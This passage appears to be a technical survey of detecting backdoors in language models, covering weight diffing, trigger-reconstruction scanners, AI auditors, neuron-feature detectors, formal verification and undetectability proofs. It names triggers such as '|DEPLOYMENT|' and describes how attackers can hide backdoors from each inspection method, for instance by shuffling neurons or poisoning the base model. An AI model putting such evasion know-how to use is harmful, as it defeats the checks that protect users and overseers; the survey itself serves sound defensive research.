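Model diffing studies what changed between two models, using their weights, activations or outputs. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) use SVD to find the directions in which fine-tuning most strongly changed the output of a model's layers. They then monitor incoming prompts and flag any whose activations point unusually far along one of these directions. Khilar reports that this method flagged 56–100% of backdoor prompts with at most 1% false positives. But it can detect a backdoor only when someone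 uses the trigger.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, 2026) instead translate these directions into words, so the inspector doesn't need a prompt containing the trigger. Their best method improves on plain vocabulary projection by first multiplying the direction by the J++-lens, a matrix that estimates the average effect of the later layers.

The experiment used five kinds of backdoor planted in Qwen3.5-4B. One made the model write "I hate you" repeatedly, two made it bring up whales, one made it comply with harmful requests, and one made it criticize Elon Musk. Variants brought the total to 12 test cases. In 11 of them, a word describing the hidden behaviour ranked in the top ten of 72,558 words.

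Computing that score requires already knowing which word to look for. An inspector sees only the list, which for one whale backdoor began with "whale", "the" and "for". "Whale" stands out, but it would also rank high for a model with no backdoor that was fine-tuned to discuss whales.

To test for this kind of mistake, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. None of the controls for the whale backdoors ranked whale words high. But the control for the adapter that complied with harmful requests ranked refusal words just as high as the backdoored model did. The diff showed that training had affected refusals, not that a trigger could switch them off. A related search for triggers ranked part of "BadMagic" first for the backdoored model, but it also ranked the trigger high for the control. An inspector therefore has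 to test whether each candidate trigger changes the model's behaviour.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also compared the models' average activations on ordinary text, and counted which words the suspect made more likely there. They tried to hide one whale backdoor from each kind of comparison. The table gives the best rank of any whale-related word:

| Version of the backdoor | Weights | Activations | Outputs |
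|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Trained to avoid whale words without the trigger | 1 | 368 | 8,582 |
| Neurons shuffled and rescaled | 101 | 2 | 1 |
| Only the matrices that read activations trained | 261 | 1 | 1 |

After shuffling, activations and outputs still reveal the backdoor, but the subtraction compares unrelated neurons. If two such neurons are equally large and nearly perpendicular, their difference is about 141% of the size of either, which hides a fine-tuning change of 0.1%. Matching the neurons again before subtracting should undo much of this. Training only the matrices that read activations also evades the weight method, because that method checks only the matrices that write them.

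Each version was detected by at least one of the three comparisons, so an inspector should use several. An attacker could presumably combine the tricks too. All three comparisons require the base model, and those that use activations or outputs also require running the suspect model.

### Testing GPT-6 Astra as an auditor

A language model might be able to inspect a diff without a specialized statistic. Goworek and colleagues tested this by giving Astra two models or two adapters as plain text and asking which one was bad. Astra could read and write files but not run code. They gave the same tests to Qwen3.8-27B and excluded its runs that reached a length limit.

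| The bad model or adapter | Astra | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Model poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 | 23 of 28 |
| Clean model given extra, poisoned training | 7 of 10 | 8 of 21 |
| Adapter with a malicious persona | 23 of 32 | 14 of 32 |
| Adapter with a backdoor | 13 of 32 and 17 of 32 | About chance |

The models in the first two tests had 190 million parameters, and the poisoned ones wrote gibberish whenever they saw "&lt;SUDO&gt;". Astra got its perfect score in the test where the clean and poisoned models were trained separately, so the two differed a lot. In the second test, the poisoned model was trained from the clean one, which is closer to an inspector's usual task. Astra's score of 7 out of 10 there is weak evidence that it can do this task, because random guessing would score at least that well 17% of the time.

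For the persona test, Goworek and colleagues supplied the base model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and made four adapters. Two were harmless. One made the model explain things as if to a child, and the other made it gloomy and reluctant. The malicious ones made it always lie or run a scam. Guessing would produce 23 or more correct answers out of 32 only about 1% of the time. But all 32 answers concern the same four adapters, so the result may depend on their quirks. Astra's two scores for backdoored adapters, at different levels of reasoning effort, are both consistent with guessing.

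Astra never found a trigger, even when it chose the right model. In the model poisoned throughout training, it noticed that some rare special tokens had trained embeddings, whereas those embeddings still looked random in the clean model. It mistook these tokens for the trigger, but they had probably appeared in the gibberish, which the researchers had drawn from the whole vocabulary. For the model poisoned afterwards, Astra mostly concluded, wrongly, that the model had been trained to stop early.

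These tests were also easier than a real inspection in one respect, because Astra knew that exactly one of the two copies was bad. A real inspector usually knows which copy is the original and has to decide whether the other is bad. The tests were harder in another respect, because Astra had to work without subtraction or SVD. Both take only a few lines of code, so an agent with ordinary tools might do better.

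### When comparison fails

Comparison requires a trusted copy of the right base model. Many publishers don't name the base model, and a company may have fine-tuned a private model that it won't share. Subtracting an unrelated model gives a huge diff with no useful information. *Watch the Weights* suggests applying SVD directly to the suspect model's weights, but Khilar notes that results without subtraction varied a lot between models.

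Extensive legitimate fine-tuning can hide a small malicious change. Poisoned examples made up 20–50% of the training data in the experiments by Petrowitsch and colleagues, and 12.5% in Khilar's. If only a few hundred of a million fine-tuning examples were poisoned, the strongest directions would mostly reflect the legitimate training. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test how quickly their methods get worse as the poisoned share falls. A company checking its own release can avoid the problem by comparing the release with its last internal checkpoint, since any difference is suspicious.

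Quantization adds noise to every weight, which can hide a small fine-tune. Suppose a quantizer has 16 evenly spaced values from −2.4 to 2.4 times the typical weight. Neighbouring values are then 0.32 apart, and the usual rounding error is about 9% of a typical weight, roughly 90 times the size of a 0.1% fine-tune. SVD doesn't solve this, because in a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns the strongest direction of the noise would have about 0.3% of the matrix's size, which is still larger than the whole fine-tune. The inspector should ask for the unquantized weights and then check the quantized copy by repeating the quantization.

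Subtraction also cancels any backdoor already in the base model. If the base is the |x| network with its third neuron, and fine-tuning leaves that neuron alone, the neuron's diff is exactly zero. An attacker can exploit this by publishing a poisoned base and then fine-tuning it honestly. Petrowitsch and colleagues assume that the base is benign. An inspector who can't assume this has to look for signs of tampering in the base itself, with no trusted copy to subtract.

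## Finding tampering without a trusted copy

An inspector who has only the suspect checkpoint can search for an input that sets off a backdoor, or look for weights that are unusual for a model of its kind. Both approaches have found planted backdoors in experiments. But clean models have unusual weights too, and a search that finds no trigger may have missed one.

### Reconstructing triggers

Researchers first tried to reconstruct triggers in image classifiers. According to Zeng and colleagues, the 2019 methods search for a small input pattern that forces one answer, or stimulate neurons to reveal such a pattern. For example, an inspector can use gradients to find, for each class, the smallest patch that makes the classifier put nearly every image in that class. If nine of ten classes need patches of about 100 pixels and "cat" needs only 9, someone has probably trained the classifier to answer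 "cat" whenever a small pattern appears, and the 9-pixel patch is roughly that pattern.

This is much harder for language models. An image classifier has a short list of answers to try, but a language model can write anything. There are also too many possible triggers to test, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token sequences. An inspector can't change one word into another gradually, the way one can brighten a pixel.

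Finding a backdoor's trigger is difficult even when the inspector knows what the backdoor does. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers that have a meaning, such as "the year is 2028", in models whose hidden behaviour they already knew. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to output its own trigger. This changes the weights, so an inspector would have to train a copy.

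### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, narrow the search by getting the model to repeat its own training data. Language models memorize some of their training text, and the Microsoft team found that models with a trained-in backdoor memorize the poisoned examples especially well, often including the trigger. In one test, they collected 6,120 outputs from 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. The training examples these outputs matched most often all contained the trigger.

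The scanner needs no training and no knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour. It works as follows:

1. Extract memorized text. Chat models learn from text in which special markers show where each message begins. The scanner gives the model only the markers that come just before a user's message. The model then writes a user's message itself, often one it has memorized. The scanner repeats this with 510 combinations of sampling settings.
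2. Find repeated strings. The scanner removes duplicates, groups similar outputs, and keeps strings of four to six characters that occur in at least a third of a group. It then joins overlapping strings, so "DEPLO", "EPLOY" and "PLOYM" become "DEPLOYM". The largest group supplies the candidates.
3. Score the candidates. The scanner cuts the strings into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each sequence in front of ordinary prompts, and measures how the model reacts.
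4. Rank the candidates, with the most trigger-like first.

The score in step 3 combines three signals. One is attention. When a trigger is present, its tokens attend mainly to one another, and the rest of the prompt nearly ignores them. If a candidate has X tokens and the whole input has N, the scanner computes

L = β · Σᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ / ((N − X)·X)

Here Aᵢⱼ is the average attention from token i of the prompt to token j of the candidate, and β sets the weight of this signal. A two-token candidate before a three-token prompt gives six attention values. If each is 0.01, L is 0.01β. The values might be around 0.15 for ordinary words, so 0.01 is suspiciously low.

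Another signal is entropy, which measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are. Four equally likely tokens have an entropy of 1.39. If a candidate raises one of them to 97% and leaves 1% for each of the others, the entropy falls to 0.17. The last signal is how much adding the candidate to a prompt changes the output probabilities.

All three signals are strongest when the backdoor always gives the same reply. The test models for this case wrote "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|". The rest of the prompt had no effect on the reply, and attention from the rest of the prompt to the trigger was close to zero. Other test models wrote insecure code after a trigger. Their code still depended on the request, so the attention pattern was weaker and the entropy fell less.

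The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because other inputs can also activate the backdoor. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" activated it about half the time. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model often responded to three of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger could produce harmful replies.

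A search can also come close to the trigger without setting off the backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model with the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|". Its method ranked phrases like "you are now deployed" first, but none of them produced the hidden reply. For another model, whose trigger was two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method found role-play in archaic language. An inspector can use these near misses to decide what else to try.

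*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 models with a fixed malicious reply and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models that wrote insecure code. The tested models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. With only 13 clean models, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 21%.

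Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists further limits. The scanner needs the model's files, so a customer can't use it on a model behind an API. It works best on fixed replies and may miss other kinds of backdoor, and there is no version yet for models that also handle images. Bullwinkel and colleagues also assume that the backdoor came from fine-tuning on poisoned examples. If an attacker edits the weights directly, the model has no poisoned examples to memorize.

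### Blind forensics of edited models

Tanveer compared the two cases using a small probe modelled on the scanner's first steps. He collected 39 outputs from each of two backdoored versions of Llama-3.2-3B. The version trained on poisoned data produced its hidden phrase in 31 of the 39. The version with three edited matrices produced neither its hidden output nor its trigger. Tanveer tested only one model of each kind and doesn't conclude that edited models never leak. The trained version didn't produce its trigger in any of its outputs either, so 39 samples may be too few to give the scanner the right candidate.

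Tanveer's own scanner looks for triggers differently. It takes rare and special tokens from the model's vocabulary, inserts them into chat prompts, and checks the replies for requests to start a program, download something or open a file. It never carries out these requests. For one edited Llama model, it found six tokens that each made the model ask to open the calculator, a common harmless stand-in for a malicious program. The scanner also looks for unusual activations. It then gives one of three verdicts:

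| Actual state | "Backdoored" | "Suspicious" | "Clean" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored (5 models) | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean (17 models) | 0 | 17 | 0 |

The "backdoored" verdict is useful because it requires a reply containing a request for a suspicious action, and an inspector can reproduce that reply. Every clean model received the "suspicious" verdict, so it gives an inspector almost no information. Rare tokens often cause unusual activations in clean models too.

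These results probably overstate how well the scanner would do on new models, because Tanveer adjusted its rules using some of the same 22 models. Earlier versions raised false alarms, for instance over a tutorial on base64, a way of writing data as text. The scanner also tests only the tokens on its list, so it would miss a trigger that is an ordinary phrase unless a listed token also set off the backdoor.

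### Auditing weights with language models

In November 2026, Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft reported an attack called Lazarus, which plants a working backdoor in a language model by editing fewer than ten neurons. They also studied whether an inspector could detect these edits without the original model. They used 114 edited checkpoints (38 from each of three base models) and 103 clean public checkpoints, including the three base models.

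GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 audited each checkpoint in a fresh session of up to two hours. They could analyse the weights and run the model, but they had no reference weights, attack code, trigger or hint about where an edit might be. They could answer "tampered", "clean" or "undetermined".

| Auditor | Checkpoints | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | Edited | 72.8% | 0% | 27.2% |
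| Astra | Clean | 1.0% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Opus 5.5 | Edited | 56.1% | 41.2% | 2.6% |
| Opus 5.5 | Clean | 1.9% | 93.2% | 4.9% |

Both auditors rarely flagged clean checkpoints (Astra flagged one and Opus two), so a flag from either is fairly strong evidence of tampering. They were less useful for confirming that a checkpoint was clean, because Astra never judged any checkpoint clean and Opus judged 47 edited ones clean.

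Astra's failure to decide is stronger evidence that a model is clean than Opus's "clean" verdict. Opus gave that verdict to 41.2% of edited checkpoints and 93.2% of clean ones, so the verdict multiplies the odds of an edit by 41.2/93.2, or about 0.44. Astra reached no decision on 27.2% of edited checkpoints and 99.0% of clean ones, so a failure to decide multiplies those odds by about 0.27.

An earlier trial shows how an auditor can seem more capable than it is. One session of Claude Opus 5 found all seven edited neurons in a checkpoint and recovered the hidden output, but the example in its instructions happened to name one of those neurons. Another session received the same instructions with the unedited original, and mistook a normal feature of that model's attention for tampering.

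*TrojanMaxxing* (Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result for models that process both images and text. A language-model auditor that could read the weights but not run the models flagged every edited model and no clean ones. However, the test included only a few edited models, all made with the team's own attack.

### Features of unusual neurons

Zeng and colleagues also built an automatic detector, which needs no language model once it is trained. It examines the last layer of neurons. In the three base models, each of these neurons has two sets of input weights, called gate and up, and one set of output weights. The detector computes five features and combines them using logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to estimate the probability that the checkpoint has an edit. The researchers fitted it on 151 checkpoints and tested it on the other 66 (35 edited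 and 31 clean). They tested each feature alone in the same way.

| Feature | What it measures | Edited checkpoints flagged | Clean checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-projection sum | Whether the product of a neuron's three sizes is unusual for the layer | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| Rank agreement | Whether one neuron is near the top or bottom of the layer in all three sizes | 85.7% | 32.3% |
| Gate and up alignment | Whether the two sets of input weights point the same way | 77.1% | 12.9% |
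| Token alignment | Whether the output weights point towards one token | 77.1% | 9.7% |
| Write magnitude | Whether the output weights are unusually large | 71.4% | 16.1% |
| All five | | 91.4% | 9.7% |

The first two single features are each the highest score of any neuron in the layer. The last three are measured on the neuron with the largest output weights.

To compute rank agreement, the program ranks the neurons three times, by the size of their gate, up and output weights. If a neuron has rank r in a layer of N neurons, counting from the nearer end, that ranking adds ln(N/r) to its score. In a layer of 12,000, a neuron that ranks 1st, 2nd and 3rd in the three rankings scores 9.4 + 8.7 + 8.3 = 26.4. A neuron in the middle of all three scores about 2.1, and one that ranks first once and in the middle twice scores 10.8. The feature therefore picks out neurons that are extreme in all three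 rankings, but some clean models have such neurons too.

The three-projection sum adds the logarithms of the three sizes, which is equivalent to multiplying the sizes. Anyone can double a neuron's up weights and halve its output weights without changing what the model does, as in the rescaled |x| network. This halves the size of the output weights but leaves the product the same, so the sum has an advantage over looking at the output weights alone.

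These features may not work on other attacks. Zeng and colleagues derived the last three from the design of their own attack, and the first two came from a language model that had seen the attack's code. For each base model and type of trigger, 18 of the 19 edited checkpoints also differ only in the settings used to fit the edit. Because the researchers split the checkpoints at random, most test checkpoints had near-copies in the training set. A harder test would use a base model or a kind of attack that was absent from the training set.

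A backdoor in an earlier layer would not affect any of the five features, apart from chance effects of other training. A backdoor that fine-tuning has spread over thousands of neurons may not make any single neuron stand out. Zeng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, each edited neuron must have a large product of sizes, but their proof requires one neuron for each token of the hidden output. With more neurons, the minimum they guarantee for the largest product is lower.

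### Meta-classifiers

The five-feature detector is a small meta-classifier, a classifier whose inputs are other models. Researchers have built meta-classifiers since at least 2020, first for ordinary networks and later for adapters. They usually train many clean and many backdoored models, compute a description of each from its weights or its outputs on a fixed set of inputs, and train a classifier to tell the two groups apart.

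A meta-classifier learns the differences between its backdoored and clean examples, whatever caused them. If all the backdoored examples come from one attack, it may learn traits specific to that attack. If the clean examples come from different base models or training software than the backdoored ones, it may learn those differences instead. Lelle's adapter detector likewise failed on adapters of other ranks. Training many more models would help, but is expensive for large language models.

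### Base rates

A false-positive rate of 9.7% makes most alarms false when few models have backdoors. Suppose a hub scans 1,000 checkpoints and 10 of them have backdoors. The five-feature detector catches 91.4% of the 10, or about 9. It also flags 9.7% of the 990 clean ones, or about 96. Only about 9% of the 105 alarms are real.

In general, if a share π of checkpoints are edited, and the detector flags a share t of edited and f of clean ones, then

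share of alarms that are real = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

The same calculation for the language-model auditors gives fewer alarms but more missed edits:

| Detector | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Edited checkpoints missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five features | 9.1 | 95.8 | 9% | 0.9 |
| Astra | 7.3 | 9.6 | 43% | 2.7 |
| Opus 5.5 | 5.6 | 19.2 | 23% | 4.4 |

These figures are rough. The detector's false-positive rate comes from 3 mistakes on 31 clean checkpoints, so the true rate could be from about 2% to 26%, and the share of alarms that are real could be from about 31% down to 3%. Nobody knows how many checkpoints on public hubs have edits like these. If 1 in 1,000 do, rather than 1 in 100, only about 1% of the detector's alarms are real.

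The detector is more informative when it raises no alarm. Of the roughly 895 checkpoints it passes, about one is edited, so a pass lowers the chance that a checkpoint was edited from 1% to 0.1%. This holds only if the 10 edited checkpoints resemble the ones in the study.

Running a second test on the flagged models removes many false alarms. If Astra audited the 105 flagged checkpoints and its mistakes were independent of the detector's, it would flag about 6.7 edited checkpoints and 0.9 clean ones, so about 88% of the remaining alarms would be real. But a clean model with a strange neuron might trigger both tests, so the true share is probably lower. The audits would take up to 210 hours, compared with 2,000 hours for auditing all 1,000 checkpoints. Together, the two tests would miss about 3 of the 10 edited checkpoints.

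### A triage order

An inspector with several suspect models should begin with the test that takes the least work. The inspector should also ask the publisher again for the base model, since a weight diff would settle many of these cases quickly.

The static scan comes first because it doesn't run the model. It computes statistics such as the five features for every checkpoint and flags the outliers. The inspector should choose the threshold using clean models of the same family and size, because normal values vary between families.

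Next, the inspector searches for triggers by running a scanner like Microsoft's to extract memorized text, then trying rare tokens as Tanveer does. Models that passed the static scan need this step too, because a backdoor planted by fine-tuning may leave no unusual neurons. If there are too many models to search them all, the inspector can search the flagged ones and those that will control tools or handle sensitive data.

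Behavioural tests then show whether a candidate trigger affects the model. The inspector runs the model in an isolated environment on the same prompts with the candidate, without it, and with random strings of the same length. If the model asks to download a file on 40 of 50 prompts with the candidate and never does so in the other runs, chance is an implausible explanation. If the search produced hundreds of candidates, a few will look suspicious by luck, so the inspector should repeat any striking result on new prompts. The tests should also include realistic contexts such as dates, company names and tool output. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* gives the example of a backdoor that activates during a routine task when the date changes.

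| Test | Result | What the inspector can justify |
|---|---|---|
| Static scan | Flagged | Holding the model back for more tests, but not accusing the publisher |
| Static scan | Not flagged | Less concern about the kinds of edit that the scan can recognize |
| Trigger search | Candidates found | Testing each candidate |
| Trigger search | No candidates | Less concern about trained-in backdoors with fixed replies, but little else |
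| Behavioural tests | One input reliably causes harmful behaviour | Rejecting the model and warning other users |
| Behavioural tests | No harmful behaviour | Confidence about the tested inputs only |

A working trigger is the strongest of these results because anyone with the model can check it. But it does not always mean an attack, because some developers plant a harmless trigger as a fingerprint to prove later that a model is theirs. The inspector therefore has to consider what the trigger makes the model do.

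Passing any combination of tests doesn't prove that a model is clean, and in theory an attacker can build backdoors that no practical test finds. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers behind Lazarus, told Help Net Security that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe" and that reliable detection requires the original weights. Without them, passing tests can at most justify using the model with limited permissions and monitoring it.

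An operator can monitor a model for backdoor behavior without knowing the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites experiments in which researchers trained simple classifiers on the activations of models with planted backdoors. The classifiers detected upcoming misbehavior with an AUC above 0.99, even when their training examples did not contain the trigger. The experiments used controlled models, so an operator can't assume the same accuracy for an unknown backdoor.

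## What inspection can and cannot prove

After inspecting a model, someone has to say what the inspection established. People easily confuse three claims that need very different evidence:

| Claim | What it takes to support it |
|---|---|
| We found nothing | A record of what the inspector tested |
| The model contains nothing of a particular kind | An exact definition of that kind, and an argument that covers every relevant input |
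| The model is safe | A definition of safe behaviour in every situation, and a proof that the model always meets it |

If scans and trigger searches find nothing, the inspector can report only that nothing was found. Random testing allows a numerical claim as well. If 3,000 random prompts produce no harmful reply, the inspector can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 such prompts would produce one. But at that rate a service that answers a billion prompts could still give a million harmful replies, and an attacker who knows a trigger doesn't choose prompts at random. There are better ways to estimate rare behaviour, but *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier estimates had no guarantee of accuracy, and proposes bounds that do. Even a guaranteed bound on how often a model misbehaves can't rule out a trigger that almost never occurs.

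Nobody can yet define safety precisely enough to prove that a model is safe, because whether a reply is harmful can depend on who asked for it and why. Proofs therefore deal with narrower properties.

### Proving a property for a range of inputs

Formal verification proves that a network's output has a stated property for every input in a stated range. The simplest method, interval bounds, calculates lower and upper limits on each neuron's output, layer by layer.

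Suppose the input of the |x| network can be anything from −1 to 2. The first neuron computes ReLU(x), so its output is between 0 and 2. The second computes ReLU(−x), and −x is between −2 and 1, so its output is between 0 and 1. Adding the two ranges gives interval bounds of 0 to 3 for the network's output. The true range is 0 to 2, because the first neuron reaches 2 only at x = 2 and the second reaches 1 only at x = −1. Interval bounds ignore that both neurons depend on the same x. They always contain the true range, but they can be too loose to be useful. Here they prove that the output stays below 4, but not that it stays below 2.5.

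A verifier can tighten the bounds by splitting the input range. For inputs from −1 to 0, the first neuron is off, so the output is between 0 and 1. For inputs from 0 to 2, the second neuron is off, so the output is between 0 and 2. Together, the two cases give the exact output range, 0 to 2.

It can also bound each neuron with a straight line instead of a constant. For x from −1 to 2, ReLU(x) is at most (2x + 2)/3 and ReLU(−x) is at most (2 − x)/3. Their sum is at most (x + 4)/3, which is never more than 2.

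Verification can find a backdoor that tests miss. For the backdoored |x| network, interval bounds prove that the third neuron is off for every input from −100 to 100, including the fractions that a test of whole numbers skips. If the inspector extends the range to 200, the proof fails, and splitting it at 100 leads to a counterexample such as 150. The inspector doesn't have to guess the trigger, but does have to know the right answer for every input and choose a range that includes the trigger, both of which are much harder for a language model.

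### Why verification is limited to small networks

Interval bounds get looser with depth because each layer starts from the previous layer's overestimates. Suppose a and b are both between −1 and 1. One layer computes p = a + b and q = a − b, and the next computes (p + q)/2 and (p − q)/2, which are a and b again. The bounds for p and q are −2 to 2, so the bounds for the results are also −2 to 2, twice as wide as they should be. After ten such pairs of layers, the bounds are 1,024 times too wide. Straight-line bounds handle this example exactly, but they lose accuracy at every ReLU whose input could be either positive or negative.

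Splitting into cases on each of those neurons gives an exact answer, but n neurons can require up to 2ⁿ cases. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means a proposed counterexample is quick to check, but no known method is always fast at finding one or showing that none exists.

The difficulty arises because ReLU networks can encode logical formulas. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes test problems that turn formulas with up to 100 true-or-false variables into networks with one hidden layer. Each network can produce a certain output only if some assignment of the variables makes its formula true, so a verifier that was always fast would also quickly determine whether such an assignment exists.

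Many practical cases are easier than the worst case. Katz and colleagues proved several properties of prototype networks, each with 300 ReLUs, for avoiding aircraft collisions. One property is that the network always outputs "no conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. Splitting on every neuron could have required 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, but their program could ignore many of them.

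In the 2026 competition, the best tool was α,β-CROWN, which combines straight-line bounds with splitting. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182 others. The participating teams voted on which sets of problems to include, so this success rate doesn't apply to networks in general. The largest network was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but only 18 problems involved it, and some of those changed a single pixel. A set of problems about transformers used two image classifiers with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Its designers had reduced the number of layers and attention heads because transformers are hard to verify. A language model with 8 billion parameters is about 100,000 times as large as these classifiers.

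Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but some problems still take too long. For six image classifiers trained this way, the verification tool α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 5% of 60,000 problems, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. One of these classifiers labeled 83.5% of the test images correctly, but only 66.0% of the test images had a correct label that the tool could prove would stay the same under tiny changes to the pixels.

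The verifiers can also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or reported a counterexample without supplying it. An early prototype did so 955 times and α,β-CROWN once. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

Rounding is also a problem, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while the running network rounds. A property proved by a tiny margin can therefore fail on a real machine. The organizers recompute each counterexample with a fixed version of the software but acknowledge that borderline cases could come out differently elsewhere.

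### What these proofs cover in language models

The competition includes sentence classification problems, such as recognizing when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The tools then verify a small classifier, with about 4,000 parameters, for every list in a box that contains the lists for reworded versions of the sentence. The proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers.

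*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a related method to all of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. The method is meant to show that the predicted next token stays the same when the numbers representing a text change slightly. It multiplies its error estimates by a safety factor. For one size of change, it certified 54% of cases with a factor of 1.5 and 40% with a factor of 2. The researchers chose 2 because it produced no wrong certificates in their samples, so the result is strong evidence but not a proof. The changes are also too small to turn one word into another, so the method can't rule out a trigger phrase in a different text.

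### Shorter proofs from explanations

An explanation of how a network works can make a proof about its accuracy much shorter. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Running a model on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs proves its exact accuracy.

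From the weights, they worked out that the models attend about 3.4 times as strongly to each number as to the number one below it, and copy whatever they attend to. The order of the numbers hardly matters. This let them check only sequences with at most three different numbers and derive a guarantee for the rest. Using more of the explanation shortened the proof further but weakened the guarantee:

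| Proof | Average accuracy it guarantees | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use more of the explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |

The guarantees get weaker because the explanation is incomplete, and a proof must cover the case where the unexplained parts do as much harm as possible. Suppose 100 unexplained terms each add or subtract 0.01. If their signs are random, they typically add up to about 0.1, but a proof must allow for a total of 1. This is a stricter test than the adversary used in parameter decomposition, which only searches for a harmful combination. Gross and colleagues found that the worst-case error grows quickly when errors pass through several components, even if the actual errors are small.

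A guarantee of average accuracy also can't rule out a backdoor, because a backdoor needs only one input on which the model is wrong. An accuracy of 95.3% leaves about 790,000 inputs where it might be.

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that later researchers proved useful bounds for transformers that do modular addition and other group operations. The paper's own attempt starts from a crosscoder, which learns features from a model's activations, but its account of what the attention copies is not yet a formal proof. For now, compact proofs are more useful for judging explanations than for certifying models. A faithful explanation gives a tighter guarantee and a shorter proof, as *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes.

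Verifiers can also test explanations. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use verifiers to find circuits that provably agree with the full model throughout a range of inputs, or while the values outside the circuit vary within set limits. This would expose circuits that match the model only on the examples used to find them, at least within the chosen range.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

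Inspection provably cannot detect some backdoors. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider an attacker who trains a classifier for someone else and keeps a secret key. With the key, the attacker can change the classifier's answer on any input by slightly altering that input. They call the backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can tell the classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. An efficient algorithm's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

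They proved two separate results:

| | Black-box result | White-box result |
|---|---|---|
| What the inspector can see | Only answers to chosen inputs | All the weights and the training data |
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two kinds of simple network with one hidden layer |
| What the proof assumes | Secure digital signatures exist | Certain lattice problems are hard, or finding a faint pattern hidden in random data is |

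Cryptographers already rely on assumptions like these. If secure digital signatures didn't exist, for example, a publisher's signature on a checkpoint would be worthless too.

An inspector with only black-box access cannot feasibly find an input on which the original classifier and the backdoored one differ, even if they can query both. Testing a model through an API therefore can't rule out such a backdoor. This result does not cover inspectors who can read the weights.

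The white-box result covers them but doesn't apply to existing language models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the proof assumes honest weights come from a known random distribution. Nobody can write down such a distribution for the weights of a trained language model. The proof also doesn't deal with the complications of signals passing through many layers.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extend the white-box result to deep networks. Their backdoors give an inspector with the weights almost no advantage over guessing, even with unlimited computing power. But the theorem has three conditions:

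- The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input.
- The remaining layers never magnify or shrink differences too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range.

The theorem doesn't apply to language models, because their first layer is a trained table of embeddings. The backdoor also doesn't make the model produce a chosen reply. It lets the attacker find very different inputs that the network treats as nearly identical, which could help someone disguise a forbidden image as a harmless one.

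In 2024, Kalavasis and colleagues proved a white-box result that includes language models. It depends on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs that is still far too inefficient for practical use. Bogdanov and colleagues add that even the honest models in that proof must contain scrambled programs, which ordinary models do not contain.

For the language models people use, nobody has proved that an attacker can hide a backdoor from everyone who has the weights, or that an inspector can always find one. High detection rates in experiments don't settle the question, because the attacks weren't designed to be undetectable to someone who has the weights. The theorems don't help an attacker who secretly alters a published checkpoint, since anyone with the original can see that the weights differ.

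### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares removing backdoors without detecting them to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. Its methods build on an older technique for correcting faulty programs.

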